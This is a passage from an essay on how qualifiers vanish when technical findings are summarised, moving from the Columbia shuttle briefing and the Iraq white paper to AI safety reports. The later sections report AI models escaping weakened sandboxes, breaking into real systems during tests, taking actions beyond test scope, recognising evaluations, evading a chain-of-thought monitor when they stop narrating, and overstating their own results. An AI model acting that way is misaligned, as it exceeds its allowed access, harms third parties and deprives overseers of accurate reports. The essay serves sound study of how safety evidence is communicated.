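Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the team that assessed the damage, noticed that a caveat had gone missing. He wrote on January 26 that Ham had probably come away thinking the analysis was complete, when one case was still open. By the time McCormack corrected this at the next meeting, the engineers had finished that case, again using Crater, and had again found no safety-of-flight issue. The correction made no difference, because the more important caveat, about the model, was still missing.

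Favourable results also reached more people than unfavourable ones. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear engineer at another NASA centre, simulated landings with two flat tyres because the foam might have damaged the wheel well. He sent his favourable results to a wide group of engineers but shared the worst scenario only with his own managers and a few others.

### Was the slide to blame?

Tufte (2003) went on to blame the software in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a discussion thread on his website. He called PowerPoint "inherently defective" and argued that blaming its users excuses a bad tool. Earlier in the thread, the communications consultant Karl Keller had blamed sloppy thinking and writing. He wrote that a vague "it" would be just as vague in any other software, and that it is bad logic in any format to conclude from tests on 3-cubic-inch pieces that the shuttle was fine.

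Don Norman, the author of *The Design of Everyday Things*, thought Tufte had misunderstood the problem. In *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*, Atkinson quotes him as saying that the point "was buried because the presenters did not think it important". This explanation is only partly convincing, because the engineers stressed the same point aloud at the briefing. They evidently thought it important, but not enough to change their conclusion.

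William Drenttel argued in Design Observer's *Edward Tufte* (2003) that PowerPoint was probably not a major contributor, because people at NASA and Boeing had recognized the danger and NASA's culture had led others to ignore them. The timing supports him. Most of what mattered had happened before anyone showed the slide:

- On January 21, a tile expert whom the managers trusted emailed colleagues that the hit "should not be a problem". He was not an expert on the leading-edge panels.
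- Between January 17 and 21, engineers made three separate requests for military images of the wing. Ham ended the effort on January 22, after asking who had a "requirement" for the images but without asking the team that was analysing the damage.
- Late on January 23, a flight director emailed Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The engineers presented their analysis nearly eight hours later.

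Managers told the engineers they would seek images only if there was a "mandatory" need. Without the images, the engineers could not prove that the damage was dangerous, so they could not prove that they needed the images. In the Board's view, this reversed the usual burden of proof, since engineers normally have to show that a flight is safe. The team considered adding a slide about the images to its presentation but dropped the idea, so the managers never saw what was arguably the most useful caveat, that the engineers could not give a confident answer without a photograph.

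The schedule added to the pressure. At a review before the previous shuttle flight, NASA had accepted foam loss as a known risk. If managers now decided that it was a danger, they would have to delay the next launch, which Ham was due to help manage. That could also delay a section of the International Space Station that NASA wanted to launch by February 2004.

A clearer slide might also have come too late, because the briefing was on the ninth day of the flight. NASA later worked out that a second shuttle, Atlantis, could conceivably have rescued the crew if managers had established before the seventh day that the damage was potentially catastrophic.

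The Mission Management Team did not see the slides at its meeting either, although Tufte notes that they also circulated by email. If the layout misled the managers, it probably did so mainly through McCormack, who had just spent 40 minutes listening to engineers explain the limits.

Tufte's position is less extreme than his remarks about software suggest. Drenttel quotes him as saying, "It's not that PowerPoint brought the Columbia down". Lee, in *Bottom-up Thinker*, quotes his argument that the style of the slides reinforced the filtering that NASA's hierarchy was already doing. In *powerpoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports*, Tufte put much of the blame for the loss of Columbia, and of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, on failures of analysis and decision-making on the ground.

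The Board accepted both explanations but gave them very different weight. It wrote that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life, and it criticized NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. But it treated the reliance on slides as one symptom of a larger failure. In a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduces, it called the management of the shuttle programme "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". To improve decisions during a flight, it recommended training managers for emergencies in orbit and photographing every shuttle there as standard. It also wanted an independent engineering authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements.

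The Columbia case shows that a precise, written caveat can be lost between analysts and decision-makers in under two hours, even with lives at stake, while the reassuring conclusion survives. The loss of the caveat may not have decided the outcome, because the managers had been reassuring one another for days. If McCormack had read out the last line of the slide, Ham might have asked for images, or she might have replied, as she had on January 21, that there was not much they could do about damage anyway.

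One case also can't show how often this happens. Investigators reconstructed the meeting minute by minute because the shuttle was lost. If the shuttle had landed safely after the same three-minute summary, few people would have read the transcript.

### When lost caveats cause alarm

Removing a qualifier strengthens the remaining claim, so the effect depends on what that claim is. At NASA, the claim was that the shuttle was safe. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a public version known as the white paper. In that case, the claim was that Iraq was a threat.

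According to an account carried by Global Policy Forum, the classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas and several nerve agents, but the public white paper started at "Baghdad has begun". It also left out an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. The official who wrote the white paper told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had dropped "we judge" and "we assess" for stylistic reasons.

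The committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The public version also omitted dissenting opinions and in one place contained threatening language that was not in the classified text. Members of the public could not check this because they had no access to the original, whereas NASA's managers could have asked for the slides.

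The white paper would have represented the estimate accurately if it had kept every caveat, but the estimate itself was unreliable. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the classified judgments on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence.

The white paper may not have begun as a summary. Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* describes a draft from July 2002, two months before Congress insisted on the estimate that the paper supposedly summarized. Some of the paper's confident sentences may therefore have had no caveats from the start.

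## How tentative AI safety results could become reassurance

Like the engineers who studied the damage to Columbia, AI companies sometimes report that they looked for a danger and found little or none. Testers try to get a model to deceive someone or break into a computer, for example, and the company reports how often it did. If it rarely or never did, anyone who repeats the result without its qualifiers will make the model sound safer than the test showed.

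Most of these results appear in system cards, the long reports that developers publish alongside new models. People who don't read them rely on the company's announcement, the news or an AI summary.

### What limits a safety result

The main caveats to a safety test result concern the model version, the test setting, how hard the testers tried to draw out the behaviour, the number of trials and whether the model identified the situation as a possible test. Each of these can change the result a great deal, as recent tests of Claude models illustrate.

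*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, now runs on new models before releasing them. It tests agents, models that can run commands and edit files on their own. Companies often run agents inside a sandbox, a closed-off workspace with restricted access to files, software and the internet. Siren's testers deliberately weaken the sandbox, give the agent a routine task and leave something outside the sandbox that would help with the task, such as a login credential. Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026).

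The version matters because models with nearly the same name can behave very differently. Faisal reports that Mythos 5 misused what it found outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, the figure was between 0.6% and 1.6%. A claim about "Mythos" with no version number could therefore be wrong by a factor of 16 or more. Models with different names can also be the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that this is true of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which have different safeguards, so a test of Mythos without safeguards doesn't directly describe what Fable's users get.

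The setting and the sample size both mattered in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%, even if the runs were independent.

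Of the limits on a test result, outsiders are least likely to think of how hard the testers tried. In Siren, the testers added pressures such as deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure. According to Faisal, removing these changed how often the models reached outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points. Removing wording that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundary made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. A tester could get a high or a low rate from the same model by changing a few sentences of the prompt, so the rate means little to someone who doesn't know what was in the prompt.

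### Removing the qualifiers from one result

Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran a separate sandbox test. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, according to Faisal. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

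The table removes one more qualifier in each row. The wordings and the readers' beliefs are illustrations, not quotations or survey results.

| Qualifier removed | Claim that remains | What a reader might believe |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a test | Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios in a weakened sandbox, down from 39% for Mythos 5 | It would behave the same way if it didn't suspect a test |
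| The model in the comparison | It did so in 3.1% of scenarios in a weakened sandbox, less than before | It is an improvement on every earlier Claude model |
| The weakened sandbox | It uses outside credentials or files in 3.1% of tasks | It breaks the rules in about one ordinary task in 32 |
| What counted as a case | It escapes its sandbox 3.1% of the time | It tries to get out no more often than that |
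| The number | Mythos 5.2 rarely escapes its sandbox | The risk is negligible |
| The version | Claude rarely escapes its sandbox | Every Claude model behaves this way |

The second belief is wrong, or at least unsupported. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance. Almost all the improvement is over Mythos 5, which had done unusually badly.

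The third row would alarm readers rather than reassure them. It omits that the scenarios deliberately tempted the model, so readers could mistake 3.1% for how often it breaks the rules in normal use. If a summary also replaces the number with "rarely", the same omission becomes reassuring, because "rarely" sounds like a description of normal use.

The fourth row depends on the definition of an escape. In *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* ("Anthropic launches the Siren honeypot system"), on the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) points out that Siren separately measures whether a model tries to reach outside the sandbox, uses something it finds there, and uses it without any reasonable authorization. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate for the most serious measure was 0.6% to 1.6%. A report on how often these models "escape"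 could therefore give a figure below 2% or above 20% from the same test.

### What the headlines kept

In a headline for the security news site Help Net Security, Pogorelec promises "less sandbox-breaking behavior". The article mentions the weakened sandbox, the percentages, the two comparison models and the suspicion of testing, but not in the headline or the first two sentences, which introduce the two models and their safeguards. Coders using the Cardiff method would have compared only the headline's unqualified claim with the system card.

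The headline is still true if "less" means less than Mythos 5. It also keeps the version number, and most headlines have little room for more. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) has a similar problem. The SecurityWeek article's short description attributes the result to Anthropic and mentions "a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests". The headline shortens this to "Fewer Sandbox Escapes", which could just as well be a count of real incidents.

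The coverage of Siren contains a more consequential change. Faisal kept Anthropic's caution that the results do not measure how often escapes happen in real use. But his article ends with the lesson that "clear rules, stated plainly, do more than any wall". According to 杨, Anthropic stressed that such measures cannot replace configuring the sandbox properly and fixing its weaknesses. A company that read only Faisal's last paragraph might write its agent a list of rules and put off repairing the sandbox.

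### A model that suspects a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Two figures for Mythos 5.2 are easy to confuse. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The figure in Anthropic's system card is 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026) in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

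The 43% figure measures something stronger than suspicion of a test. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. A summary would exaggerate if it gave 96% as the share of cases in which suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and it would understate the problem if it gave 43% as the share in which the model suspected anything.

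cheema's main objection is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of which way this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would make 3.1% too low. But the error could also go the other way. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during tests in which they had instructions describing a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

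Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If training explains the fall from 39% to 3.1%, much of the improvement should carry over to real work, but perhaps very little will if the models recognized the tests. 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established the cause, though its researchers think that training on respecting boundaries may have helped. When a summary gives the two percentages but omits this disagreement, readers have no reason to consider that the models may have recognized the tests.

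### Why "we found none" is fragile

A result of zero is easier to misread than a low percentage, which at least shows that something happened. "We found none" can easily become "there are none". In a document about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that "Our monitoring did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) or of several other kinds of serious misbehaviour. If a summary leaves out "our monitoring", the sentence becomes a claim about the model, when Anthropic had only reported what it detected.

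The first weakness of finding no failures is statistical, because a model that rarely misbehaves may not do so during the test. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and the model never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials would therefore have a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of passing the whole test.

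Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n trials with no cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

| Trials with no cases | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases if people gave the model a million comparable tasks. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and the test can't show which of these is right.

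The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Faisal reports that when Anthropic combined three protective measures in Siren, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models. For 1,700 independent trials, the upper limit would be about 0.2%, but the scenarios reuse the same 26 sandboxes. In the extreme case where the sandbox alone determined the outcome, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the limit would be about 11%. The correct limit is presumably somewhere in between, so a reader who knows only the number of scenarios will guess too low.

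The test may also be bad at catching the problem, and more trials can't fix that. In another illustration, 200 of 1,000 imaginary models have a hidden problem, so the starting probability (the "prior") is 20%. The test never raises a false alarm, so all 800 sound models pass.

| Chance that the test catches a problem | Models with the problem that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a model that passed has the problem |
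|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 800 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 40 | 800 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 100 | 800 | 11% |
| 10% | 180 | 800 | 18% |

Suppose the test really has a 50% chance of catching the problem, and the testers said so in their report. Someone who reads the full report should conclude that there is an 11% chance the model has the problem. Someone who reads a summary that gives only the clean result has to guess how good the test was. If they assume 95%, their estimate falls to 1.2%, about a ninth of what it should be. The last row is close to what happens when a model recognizes the test and behaves well because of it, which makes a clean result very weak evidence.

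How much this matters depends on the prior. If only 2% of models had the problem, the two estimates would be 1.0% and 0.1%. The reader of the summary would still be wrong by a factor of ten, but might reasonably make the same decision with either estimate.

Testers seldom know the catch rate exactly, but they can sometimes show how it depends on their methods. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test of whether sabotage could get past a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The monitor missed none of the sabotage when the model narrated what it was doing, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped narrating. A summary that gave only the first result would omit that it depends on the model's narration.

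### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how a careful count can change. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents and reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

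*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic had missed it at first because, to publish quickly, it had used an AI agent to find the transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

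Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

That is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but it doesn't rule out less serious cases. It also depends on the first scan, because Claude reviewed only about 2% of the transcripts. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small check, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The assessment also doesn't cover the incident in AISI's test, as Anthropic says near the beginning. Someone who read that Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts and found four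 incidents could easily think that four was the total.

In its July report, Anthropic described three incidents it had found and said it would update the post if details changed, so the report was not misleading. But a reader who remembered "three incidents" as the number that had happened would have been wrong within weeks.

### When a model writes the report

AI models now run experiments and write them up, work that until recently only people did. Findings can therefore be overstated in the original report as well as in summaries of it.

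In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This is weaker evidence of overstatement, because researchers can reject a result for many other reasons.

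Anthropic noticed a related fault in Mythos 5.2 when teams of specialists used it to plan biological research. The system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

None of these were safety reports. If a write-up exaggerates how well a training method works, the next person to try the method will probably be disappointed. Exaggerating how well a safeguard works could do more harm, because people may not find out that the safeguard is weak until it fails.

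There is some evidence that newer models summarize their work more honestly. Digital Applied, citing the June system card, reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries of its own coding work were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it was more likely to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false. That matters if a company facing a release deadline asks a model to draft its safety report.

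The rates of hedge loss found in earlier research should not be applied directly to safety reports, because those studies used hospital records, medical trials and scientific abstracts. A radiologist's "possible" is a single word that a model can delete, whereas the limits of a safety test may take up several paragraphs, which a model might leave out entirely or mention only once. The medical results are still a good reason to test summaries of system cards. A simple test would list the qualifiers in a card, ask several models to summarize it and count how many qualifiers remain. Testers could then ask readers how likely they think the model described in the card is to misbehave.

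### Unread reports and false alarms

An accurate report is of little use to someone who never opens it. Digital Applied counted 319 pages in the June system card and complained that most coverage had stopped at the main table of benchmark scores. A reader may be better off with a summary that omits some caveats than with no safety information at all. A summary can also criticize the report it covers. Mowshowitz, commenting on the Mythos 5.2 card, agrees only "tentatively" that the risk of misalignment remains low, and disputes Anthropic's decision about another risk category outright.

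People deciding whether to release a model can read the full report and question whoever ran the tests, so a poor news headline may hardly matter to them. It matters more to customers deciding how much access to give an agent and to members of the public deciding whether to worry.

Lost qualifiers can also make AI sound more dangerous than the evidence shows. Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" in software. Tom's Hardware reported that the claim relied on just 198 manual reviews, and that Anthropic itself had concluded that one widely discussed flaw was not critical. A representative sample of 198 can support an estimate about thousands, but readers who see only "thousands" will assume that someone checked them all. AISI's test result could mislead readers in a similar way if "nine of 43 runs" became "Claude attacks real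 people a fifth of the time".

Even a developer's own summary can misstate its report's findings. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body of the report gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. After later incidents, it raised its rating to "low" in the document on Mythos 5.1. The summary's original rating was closer to this later judgment than the report's was, though the later judgment concerned a newer model.

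Requiring every safety summary to include every qualifier could bury the one that ought to change a decision, much as the Columbia slide did. Readers also had more difficulty with GPT-6 Astra's heavily qualified rewrites.

A writer with room for only one caveat can choose the one whose omission would most change the reader's estimate. For the sandbox result, the model's suspicion that it was being tested matters much more than the margin of error around 3.1%. The true rate in that test is probably close to 3.1%, but the model's suspicion affects whether the result applies outside the test at all. The writer could say, "Anthropic says that the model often suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict."
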